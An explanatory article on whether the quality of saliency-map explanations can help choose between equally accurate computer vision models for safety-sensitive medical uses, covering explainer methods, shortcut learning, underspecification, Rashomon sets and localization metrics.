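# Explanation quality as a criterion for choosing computer vision models in safety-sensitive uses

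## What does it mean to choose a vision model by its explanations?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, or a probability for each of several labels. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label with millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Developers don't write the classification rules by hand and can't simply read them off the weights. Model selection means choosing which of several trained models, or which saved version of one model, to deploy. Developers mostly choose by accuracy. When a mistake could injure someone, some researchers want them to also consider the quality of the explanations that accompany the model's outputs.

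Suppose a hospital is choosing between two classifiers, A and B, that have the same test score for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. For every X-ray, a separate program draws a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the classifier's output. A's heatmaps highlight the lung, while B's highlight the border of the image, where there is no anatomy, though the X-ray department may have put a letter there. The heatmaps seem to give the hospital a strong reason to prefer A, but how strong that reason is depends on what the heatmap program computes.

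An explainer is a method that takes a model and an image and returns an explanation of the model's output. A saliency map is an explanation that gives every pixel a number for its influence on that output, and it is usually displayed as a heatmap.

Vision models can nearly tie on classification performance. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained 11 networks on three sets of images. On the COVID-19 X-rays, all 11 reached a ROC AUC of at least 0.98, where ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Their saliency maps differed far more. With the explainer Grad-CAM, the share of top-ranked pixels inside the region that clinicians had marked as infected ranged from 0.195 to 0.349. The network with the highest share had the lowest ROC AUC, and its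 training had not converged.

### How developers normally choose

A developer divides the labelled images into three sets. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights on the training set, and the developer compares versions and settings on the validation set. The developer uses the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new images. Cedro and Chlebus put 70% of their images into training, 20% into validation and 10% into testing. They trained each network for up to 100 passes over the training images, stopping early if the validation error had not improved for 12 passes. Keeping the version with the lowest validation error is a simple form of model selection, and a developer can choose between two architectures in the same way.

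Developers must not use the test set to choose a model. The winner of any comparison leads partly by luck, so its score on the images used for that comparison will overstate how well it performs on new ones. For the same reason, a developer who wants to choose a model by its heatmaps should generate them on validation images.

None of this protects the hospital against classifier B. If the letter on the border is correlated with pneumonia in all three sets, it works as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label but is not the evidence the model is meant to use. The hospital cannot detect such a shortcut from the scores.

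### How the explainers work

The oldest and cheapest method uses plain gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model that just adds up the pixels, each times a fixed weight. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is nothing like that simple, but very close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear formula approximates its score for class $c$:

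$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map shows the absolute value of each entry or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the pixel's three colour channels. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network.

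A gradient measures only how the output responds to a slight change in the input, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient assigns the input zero importance, even though the input alone moved the output from 0 to 1. A classifier that already assigns its label a probability near 1 can behave the same way.

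Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image, fades it in steps into the real image, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the path's length, 2, gives the input a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the network's output. In general, the credits of all pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. The method needs about 20 to 300 gradient computations per image.

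Integrated gradients also needs a baseline image. With a black baseline, the factor in front of the integral is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit even if its darkness is what the network responds to. This is a problem for X-rays, where air appears dark. Sundararajan and colleagues derive the method from axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

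Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works further inside the network. A convolutional network runs banks of small filters over the image, and each filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer yields a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of that grid and averages over the $Z$ cells, which gives one weight per filter. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and drops whatever is negative:

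$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative cells to zero because they probably belong to other classes. For VGG-16, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the image. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell covers a 16 × 16 block, which is too coarse to outline a small lesion. The averaging also loses information. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), who work on satellite and aerial images, cite a scene with five airplanes in which Grad-CAM localized only one. Vision Transformers, a newer family of networks, process an image as a set of patches and have no final convolutional layer, so Cedro and Chlebus had to attach the method to another layer. As a result, "Grad-CAM" is not quite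 the same procedure for every model in a comparison.

RISE does without the inside of the network altogether. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw a random 7 × 7 grid of open and closed cells, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it a little, darken the image wherever the mask is closed, and record the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the class under mask $i$. Write $m_i(\lambda)$ for how open mask $i$ is at pixel $\lambda$ (0 for closed, 1 for open) and $\bar m$ for the expected openness. After $N$ masks the value for that pixel is

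$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{p_1 m_1(\lambda) + p_2 m_2(\lambda) + \dots + p_N m_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar m}$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, apart from the smoothing, this is the average prediction over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Running the model on that many masks is slow, and the sampling leaves some noise in the map. But RISE needs only inputs and outputs, so a hospital could run it on a classifier whose vendor keeps the weights secret.

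### Three things "explanation quality" can mean

People who call A's explanations better than B's may have any of three properties in mind, and the properties can come apart.

One is faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what changes the model's output. It is a property of the explainer as applied to that model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to vision models. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. Petsiuk and colleagues give a visual example in which a network labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road. A map that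 highlights the road is correct, but it gets a lower score when it is compared with the outline of the car.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that no map much simpler than the network can represent the true causes of its output without loss, and Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly call for judging faithfulness by degree, not as all or nothing. Measuring that degree remains what *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls an "open validation problem".

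Quality can also mean that the model relies on the right evidence. *Right for the Right Reason* (2020) defines a classifier's explanation quality as the degree of alignment between the object and the explanation, averaged over the images that the model classifies correctly. Cedro and Chlebus define it similarly, as the explanation's agreement with an expert's mask. When the hospital compares A and B, it cares whether each model relies on the right evidence, but nobody observes this directly. The measurement depends on an explainer, so it is only as accurate as the explainer is faithful to the model.

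In the last sense, an explanation is good if it helps a person do something, such as pick the better model. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the weaker AlexNet, using only images that both had labelled correctly. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale where +1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and +2 clearly more reliable. Their average rating was 1.27 with a sharpened form of Grad-CAM, so people can tell a stronger network from a weaker one by the maps alone. The average was still 1.00 with an older method called Guided Backpropagation, whose maps Selvaraju and colleagues describe as nearly identical for different classes. Those maps evidently helped the workers compare the networks, even though they could hardly have shown why a network chose a particular label.

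Jacovi and Goldberg give an extreme example, an imagined explainer for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, but they would learn nothing true about the model's reasoning. Real user tests also need careful interpretation. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to identify the most accurate of three classifiers from explanations alone. The researchers had picked the images because the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations for them. This is a sound test of whether people understand the maps, but it cannot show that reasonable maps generally go with accurate models.

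### A bad heatmap can come from the model or from the explainer

Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a case in which the model was at fault. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine pictures of each. Validation accuracy was good, but test accuracy was only 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, a retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The example is convincing because the picture counts, the particular mistakes (female doctors labelled as nurses), and the gain after retraining all support what the heatmaps suggested.

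Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, report the opposite case. They made images with one or two crosses, and the label was the number of crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box in a bottom corner also indicated the label, but in the validation images it indicated the wrong one. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got every validation image wrong. Another network trained only on images in which random shuffling had destroyed everything but the crosses, so it could not learn to use the box, and it generalized well. Yet its saliency maps still put weight on the box, so someone choosing between models by their heatmaps would have rejected a good one.

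An explainer can also make a model look better than it is. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from. They compared these methods with edge detectors, which trace outlines in any picture. With such a method, classifier A's neat maps of the lung could simply be outlines of the ribs. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that some of those failures may come from the experimental tasks rather than the methods, so it is disputed which methods fail. But even on small logical tasks, where the researcher knows which inputs matter, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, found that every saliency method they analysed missed needed information in some scenarios.

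A flawed heatmap can come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and the heatmap alone does not show which. Only a fault in the model is a reason to reject the model. Sundararajan and colleagues say they could not think of an empirical test that would separate the model's errors from the explanation method's. One way around this is to deliberately create a fault in the model. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) modifies bird photographs to include artifacts that a network can exploit, then tests whether five kinds of saliency map reveal them.

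The hospital cannot rebuild its classifiers like that, but it can test the suspicion about B directly by altering the borders of the X-rays and checking whether the output changes. Replacing each border with one from another patient's X-ray would be a fairer test than painting it black. Klotz and colleagues show an aerial image in which a black patch over part of a field raised the network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99, presumably because its training images contained no such patches.

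A difference between two models' maps does carry some information. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function that a network computes, so if it gives A and B different maps for the same image, their outputs must differ for some images, though perhaps only for half-faded ones that no X-ray machine produces. Grad-CAM also depends on an internal layer, so its maps can differ even when the two networks' outputs are the same for every image.

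### Choosing a model is not choosing an explainer

Most published benchmarks of explanation quality hold the model fixed and compare explainers. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) proposes its scores as criteria for choosing an explainer and reports them for one type of network, ResNet-50. Klotz and colleagues tested five explainers with ten metrics on three sets of satellite and aerial images, and gave advice on which explainers and metrics to use. A hospital choosing between two classifiers needs to hold the explainer fixed and compare the models.

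A table made to compare explainers can mislead when it is used to compare models. Petsiuk and colleagues tested four explainers on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They remark that the values are better for ResNet-50 and find this intuitive because it classifies better. This is true for only one of their two measures, the one that adds the important pixels back to a blurred image. On the other measure, which removes those pixels, VGG-16 has the better value with all four explainers.

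Fewer studies actually choose between models, and two early ones did not use images. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) had people use explanations to choose between two text classifiers, where the one with higher test accuracy did worse on new data. *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers* (2019) built pairs of models within 0.1% of each other in validation accuracy but at least 5% apart on the test set, and chose between them by the number of untrustworthy explanations.

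Even then, one still has to choose an explainer. Among other models, Cedro and Chlebus compared a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50, both pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. The two perform almost equally on the COVID-19 X-rays, with ROC AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00. Their agreement with the clinicians' masks, averaged over three training runs, was as follows:

| Explainer | ResNet-34 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
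|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.290 | 0.247 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.235 | 0.201 |
| GradientSHAP (averages gradients over several noisy baselines) | 0.233 | 0.198 |
| Feature Permutation (swaps patches between images) | 0.347 | 0.292 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.219 | 0.266 |

A developer who happened to use Grad-CAM would deploy the ResNet-50, but would choose the ResNet-34 after using any of the other four explanation methods with the same X-rays and masks.

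## Why is test accuracy not enough to choose a model?

Test images normally come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images, so two models with the same test score can perform very differently elsewhere. Test scores alone are therefore not enough to choose a model, even if a developer has reason to ignore the heatmaps because which model scores best on them depends on the explainer.

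*Elbow trauma in children* describes two models that look for abnormalities in children's elbow X-rays. On the internal test set, their ROC AUCs were 0.983 and 0.975, a gap too small to predict how much they would differ on X-rays of 120 patients from outside, where the AUCs were 0.916 and 0.793. The weaker model raised a false alarm for 32 of the 61 patients whose X-rays were normal, and the stronger one for 12.

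### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that underspecification often causes such surprises. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The training data and the test score then don't determine which of these models the developer gets.

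Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the first weeks, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. The values $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model of an epidemic, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first pair and about 5% with the second. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on where it starts.

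A neural network has millions of weights, and many different combinations of them can fit the same training data. To find out whether this matters, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting models performed equally well on ordinary test images. Then they ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on images chosen to probe a specific requirement.

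Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on everyday photographs, averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation between copies of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted which copies would be most accurate on damaged ones, so a developer could not have found the robust copies by picking the highest score. A larger network with much more pretraining was more accurate on the pixelated photographs, but accuracy still varied between its copies about nine times as much there as on the ordinary ones.

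One of their medical experiments used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on retinal photographs from the United States and India. They did this ten times, changing only the random initialization for the further training. They compared the ten models on 3,712 ordinary test images and 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

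The ROC AUC varied more between models on the new camera. A smaller test set produces more variation by chance, but D'Amour and colleagues found that this probably could not explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). For two of the models, they also plotted how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two curves were nearly identical for the four familiar camera types and clearly different for the new one.

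The retinal experiment is limited evidence because it tested only ten models with one unfamiliar camera, and a p-value does not measure how many patients would be affected. The same team's experiment on skin photographs provided even weaker evidence. Accuracy seemed to vary systematically between models for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the variation for another was consistent with chance (p = 0.29), and the team calls these results exploratory. Still, the retinal models were trained with the same procedure on the same images, and the ordinary test did not show that they differed.

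### Shortcuts

The random seeds don't explain what the worse models were relying on. In medical imaging, the answer is often a shortcut.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* shows how much a shortcut can raise a test score. A network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems had a ROC AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the first two systems, and ranking patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could therefore get most of the way to a good test score by recognizing which hospital system an X-ray came from.

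The early COVID-19 detectors are the best-known case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many teams had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. They built a dataset the same way, taking positives from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negatives from a repository of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, would then predict the diagnosis.

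Their network did very well on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. (Measured from the ROC AUC of 0.5 that guessing gives, a perfect model that lost half would fall from 1 to 0.75.) Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first dataset also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations, but simpler models did not generalize any better, and the drop persisted when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

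They then drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers, the diaphragm, the edges of the image and arrows drawn on the X-rays.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the maps by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative X-ray's odds by more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds by as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive ones, raised the odds by a factor of about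 700. These numbers come from individual images, but they are hard to explain if the network relied only on signs of disease.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at a second hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. Networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. A model that used such features could keep part of its performance for the wrong reasons. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is an inference, because they showed that such features carry over but not how much of the remaining performance depends on them.

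Other studies found similar problems in COVIDx, a public collection that many teams used. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), three published detectors had ROC AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx test images but performed much worse on images from elsewhere. A clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy lung areas typical of COVID-19. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast also differed between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Heatmaps are poorly suited to revealing such a shortcut because sharpness is a property of the whole image.

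A model that avoids shortcuts may score lower in internal testing. The detector in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had a ROC AUC of only 0.82 in internal testing, but it stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. A developer who looked only at internal scores would have preferred any of the three COVIDx detectors, although their scores come from different images and so are not strictly comparable with this one's.

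### Do current models still learn shortcuts?

Those detectors are now old, and some newer systems perform nearly as well on external data as on internal data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies from 2022 to 2025, includes a chest CT model that scored 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally, and a commercial prostate MRI system that scored 0.95 and 0.91.

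*RoentMod* (2025) introduces a program that edits real chest X-rays, and its experiments indicate that state-of-the-art diagnostic models may still use shortcuts. It proposes that one cause is training models to predict several findings at once, which is how many current models learn. When two findings often occur together, a model can use one as a stand-in for the other. A heatmap for one disease could then highlight a part of the lung that shows a different disease.

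*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists shortcuts documented in other kinds of images, including surgical ink on the skin and the make of an MRI scanner. Another is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that recognizes the tube will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Networks can also pick up cues that people can't see. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for preventing shortcut learning and notes that models that rely on shortcuts fail when the scanner or the hospital changes.

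Models can also disappoint for reasons other than shortcuts. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, from 2026, reports ROC AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in testing but only 64.7% accuracy on 68 cases in a clinic. It attributes the poor clinical result mainly to how the developers had divided their images, which put photographs of the same patient in both the training and test sets. When they divided the images by patient, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Heatmaps would probably not have exposed this mistake.

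### Rashomon sets

Researchers have a name for a group of models that are almost equally good. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the "Rashomon effect", after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error lies within a small margin of the best one's:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) < \hat{L}(\tilde f) + \epsilon \,\}$$

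Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models being compared, $\hat L$ is the average error on the validation images, $\tilde f$ is the reference model (usually the best one found), and $\epsilon$ is the margin. With ROC AUC in place of error, a margin of 0.02 would cover all 11 networks that Cedro and Chlebus trained on COVID-19 X-rays. The researcher chooses the margin, and a wide one includes models that are actually worse.

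For deep networks, nobody can list the whole set of models that perform about equally well on a task. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents what it calls the first method to approximate such a set for computer vision. The method covers networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples. For other networks, researchers train many copies and keep those that perform well.

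In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on two standard sets of small images. They varied one source of randomness in each pool, such as the starting weights or the order of the training images, except for one pool in which they varied all of them. They then compared saliency maps from four explainers for pairs of models that gave the same image the same label. Models with similar performance could rely on different features, and a larger Rashomon set (the group of models that perform about equally well) did not necessarily mean less agreement between the maps. So a developer can't tell from the size of this set how much the models' explanations will differ. Apicella and colleagues caution that differing maps do not prove that the networks work differently inside.

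*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured how much driving models disagree about which input features matter. The models predicted what a car would do from a description of each scene, including details such as the distance to a pedestrian, rather than from pixels. Of 116 neural networks, 32 were within 5% of the best. The study ranked about 45 input features by their influence on each network's output and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The average was 0.07, or 0.14 when counting only correct predictions. For a set of 100 simpler models based on decision trees, the corresponding averages were 0.32 and 0.40.

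These values probably make the disagreement look worse than it is. Kendall's W covers the whole ranking, including the order of many features that hardly matter. The models agreed much more on which features were most influential. Models can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Spieker and colleagues mention a scene with a person on the crossing and a ball rolling into the street, where either is a good reason to stop. They suspect that some of their models picked up chance correlations, but they can't distinguish those from legitimate alternatives with their data.

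### The argument for using explanations

The case for choosing between models by their explanations has four steps:

1. Accuracy often leaves several models tied.
2. The tied models use different evidence.
3. Some of that evidence will fail in deployment.
4. Explanations may show which models rely on it.

The retinal and elbow models are strong evidence that models can tie on test accuracy and still differ greatly. The evidence that tied vision models differ in their shortcuts is less direct. The clearest numbers from D'Amour and colleagues are for language models. They trained 100 versions of one model that differed only in their random seeds, and all of them did about equally well at judging whether two sentences were similar. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

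Sometimes the tied models all use the same bad evidence. If a side marker predicts the diagnosis perfectly throughout the training data, every well-trained model may learn to use it, whatever its seed. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the detectors' architecture had a limited effect, whereas better data made a sizable difference. If every model has the same flaw, comparing heatmaps cannot help a developer find a good one. At best, the heatmaps would show that the developer should reject them all and collect new images.

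The COVID-19 detectors also show that evidence a model relies on can stop predicting the diagnosis at a new hospital, although a patient's sex may still predict it there. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests to find such failures. If the hospital from the first section has labelled X-rays from the place where it will use classifier A or B, it should compare the two on those. Explanations are more useful when there are no such X-rays, or when nobody knows what to test. For example, DeGrave and colleagues tested the side markers and the shoulders after their saliency maps highlighted them.

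Whether explanations reliably identify the better model is contested and needs to be tested by experiment. DeGrave and colleagues believe that hospitals should not deploy a model without examining its explanations, but in their own study, poor performance on new X-rays first revealed a problem, and the edited images confirmed the cause. In the experiment by Viviano and colleagues, the network that counted crosses generalized well despite its bad maps.

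Heatmaps should also be compared with warning signs that need less computation. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests two classifiers, trained at an American hospital, on radiographs from hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. Their internal ROC AUCs were similar, at 0.847 and 0.837. For each of 303,768 decisions per model, the study records how far the explanation concentrates on the relevant anatomy, along with two signals that need no explainer: how close the output was to the decision threshold and how much the output changed when the image was slightly altered.

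## How is explanation quality measured?

A developer who wants to compare how much two models' heatmaps concentrate on the relevant anatomy has to turn the heatmaps into numbers. An explanation score is the number a metric assigns to one model's explanations, produced by one explainer on one set of images. There is no standard metric. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use explanation metrics. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups, counting only those that need no human participants.

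Klotz and colleagues group metrics for saliency maps into five families. Localization metrics test whether a map covers the right region, and faithfulness metrics test whether it reflects what changes the model's output. The other three measure a map's stability, simplicity and dependence on what the model has learned.

### Localization

Localization is how well a saliency map agrees with a reference mask, the region an expert has marked as containing the evidence for the label. In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $M$ is the set of pixels inside the mask, $|M|$ is the number of pixels in $M$, and $n$ is the number of pixels in the image.

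The simplest localization metric is the pointing game. A map passes if its highest-valued pixel lies inside the mask, and the score is the share of maps that pass:

$$\text{pointing game} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Only the highest pixel in each map counts, so very different maps can get the same result. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) shows two maps that both pass, although one has 61.6% of its total value on the zebras it should highlight and the other has only 14.7% on the right object, a person. A third map has 64.6% of its value on a horse but fails because its highest pixel lies just outside the animal.

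Relevance rank accuracy uses more of the map. It takes the pixels with the highest values, as many as the mask contains, and gives the share of them that lie inside the mask:

$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|\,\mathrm{Top}_{|M|} \cap M\,|}{|M|}$$

The results from Cedro and Chlebus in the first section are rank accuracies. This metric considers only the order of the pixels. Relevance mass accuracy considers the values themselves, and for a map without negative values it is the share of the total that falls inside the mask:

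$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i}$$

The percentages for the zebras and the horse are mass accuracies, except that Raatikainen and Rahtu enlarge the mask by a few pixels on every side. They do this because the outer edge of an object may also help a model recognize it.

Pixelwise ROC AUC treats every pixel as a case to classify, with the mask as the correct answer. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel inside the mask has a higher value than a randomly chosen pixel outside it, where a tie counts as half:

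$$\text{pixelwise ROC AUC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,(n-|M|)} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \notin M} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big)$$

Some explainers, including Integrated Gradients, also give negative values to pixels that count against the label. Cedro and Chlebus propose a metric for such maps, Dual-Polarity Precision. With $s_i^+$ for the positive part of a value and $s_i^-$ for the size of its negative part, it averages the share of positive value inside the mask and the share of negative value outside it:

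$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{\sum_{i \in M} s_i^+}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^+} + \frac{\sum_{i \notin M} s_i^-}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^-} \right)$$

If a map has no negative values, the second fraction counts as zero.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) had already scored both positive and negative values without masks, in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They join four images into a mosaic, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. Positive values on the first two images and negative values on the others count as correct. Experts don't have to draw masks, but the method can only show whether the map highlights the right image, not the right part of it.

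These metrics can rank the same two maps differently. For example, suppose an image has 16 pixels, 4 of them inside the mask. Map A has values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 inside the mask, and 0.6, 0.3 and ten zeros outside it. Map B has four values of 0.5 inside the mask, and one value of 0.7 and eleven of 0.2 outside it.

| Metric | Map A | Map B | Uninformative map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | pass | fail | passes 25% of the time |
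| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Pixelwise ROC AUC | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.50 |
| Dual-Polarity Precision | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

For rank accuracy, A's four highest values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first two are inside the mask. B's four highest are the 0.7, which is outside the mask, and three of the four 0.5s inside it. For mass accuracy, A has 1.9 of its total of 2.8 inside the mask, while B has 2.0 of 4.9, because its eleven small background values add up. For the ROC AUC, there are 4 × 12 = 48 pairs of an inside and an outside pixel. In A, the two high inside values are higher than all 12 outside values, and the two low ones are higher than 10 each, so the inside pixel is higher in 44 pairs. In B, each inside pixel is higher than all but one of the outside pixels, which also gives 44 pairs.

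Map A has a clean background but misses half of the region, while map B marks the whole region but also assigns value everywhere else. Which map is better depends on which fault matters more, and a developer has to decide that before looking at the scores. Metrics also disagree in real benchmarks.

A high ROC AUC can be especially misleading when the mask is small. Suppose the mask marks a lesion that covers 1.4% of an image, and every pixel in it ranks just below the top 5% of the pixels outside. The ROC AUC is 0.95, but the rank accuracy is zero because outside pixels fill all the top places. A heatmap that displays only the strongest values would not highlight the lesion.

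Even perfect localization doesn't show that the model uses the right evidence. A chest drain can run through the area that an expert marks as collapsed lung, so a model that has learned to recognize drains could score well. A model can also lose points for using context outside the mask, like the network that recognized a car partly by the road. Cedro and Chlebus point out that their masks may leave out cues that doctors use.

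### Chance levels

The last column of the table is for a map that contains no information about the mask. A localization score is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

For rank accuracy, suppose that the map orders the pixels at random. Each of the $|M|$ top places then goes to a pixel inside the mask with probability $|M|/n$. On average, $|M| \times |M|/n$ of the top pixels lie inside the mask, and dividing by $|M|$ gives

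$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RRA}] = \frac{|M|}{n}$$

The chance level is the mask's share of the image, which is 4/16, or 0.25, in the example. If the mask covers the whole image, every map scores 1, a problem that Klotz and colleagues raise for satellite images in which a single forest fills the frame. The pointing game has the same chance level, and so does mass accuracy for a uniform map, which has the same positive value at every pixel. Pixelwise ROC AUC instead has a chance level of 0.5 for a mask of any size.

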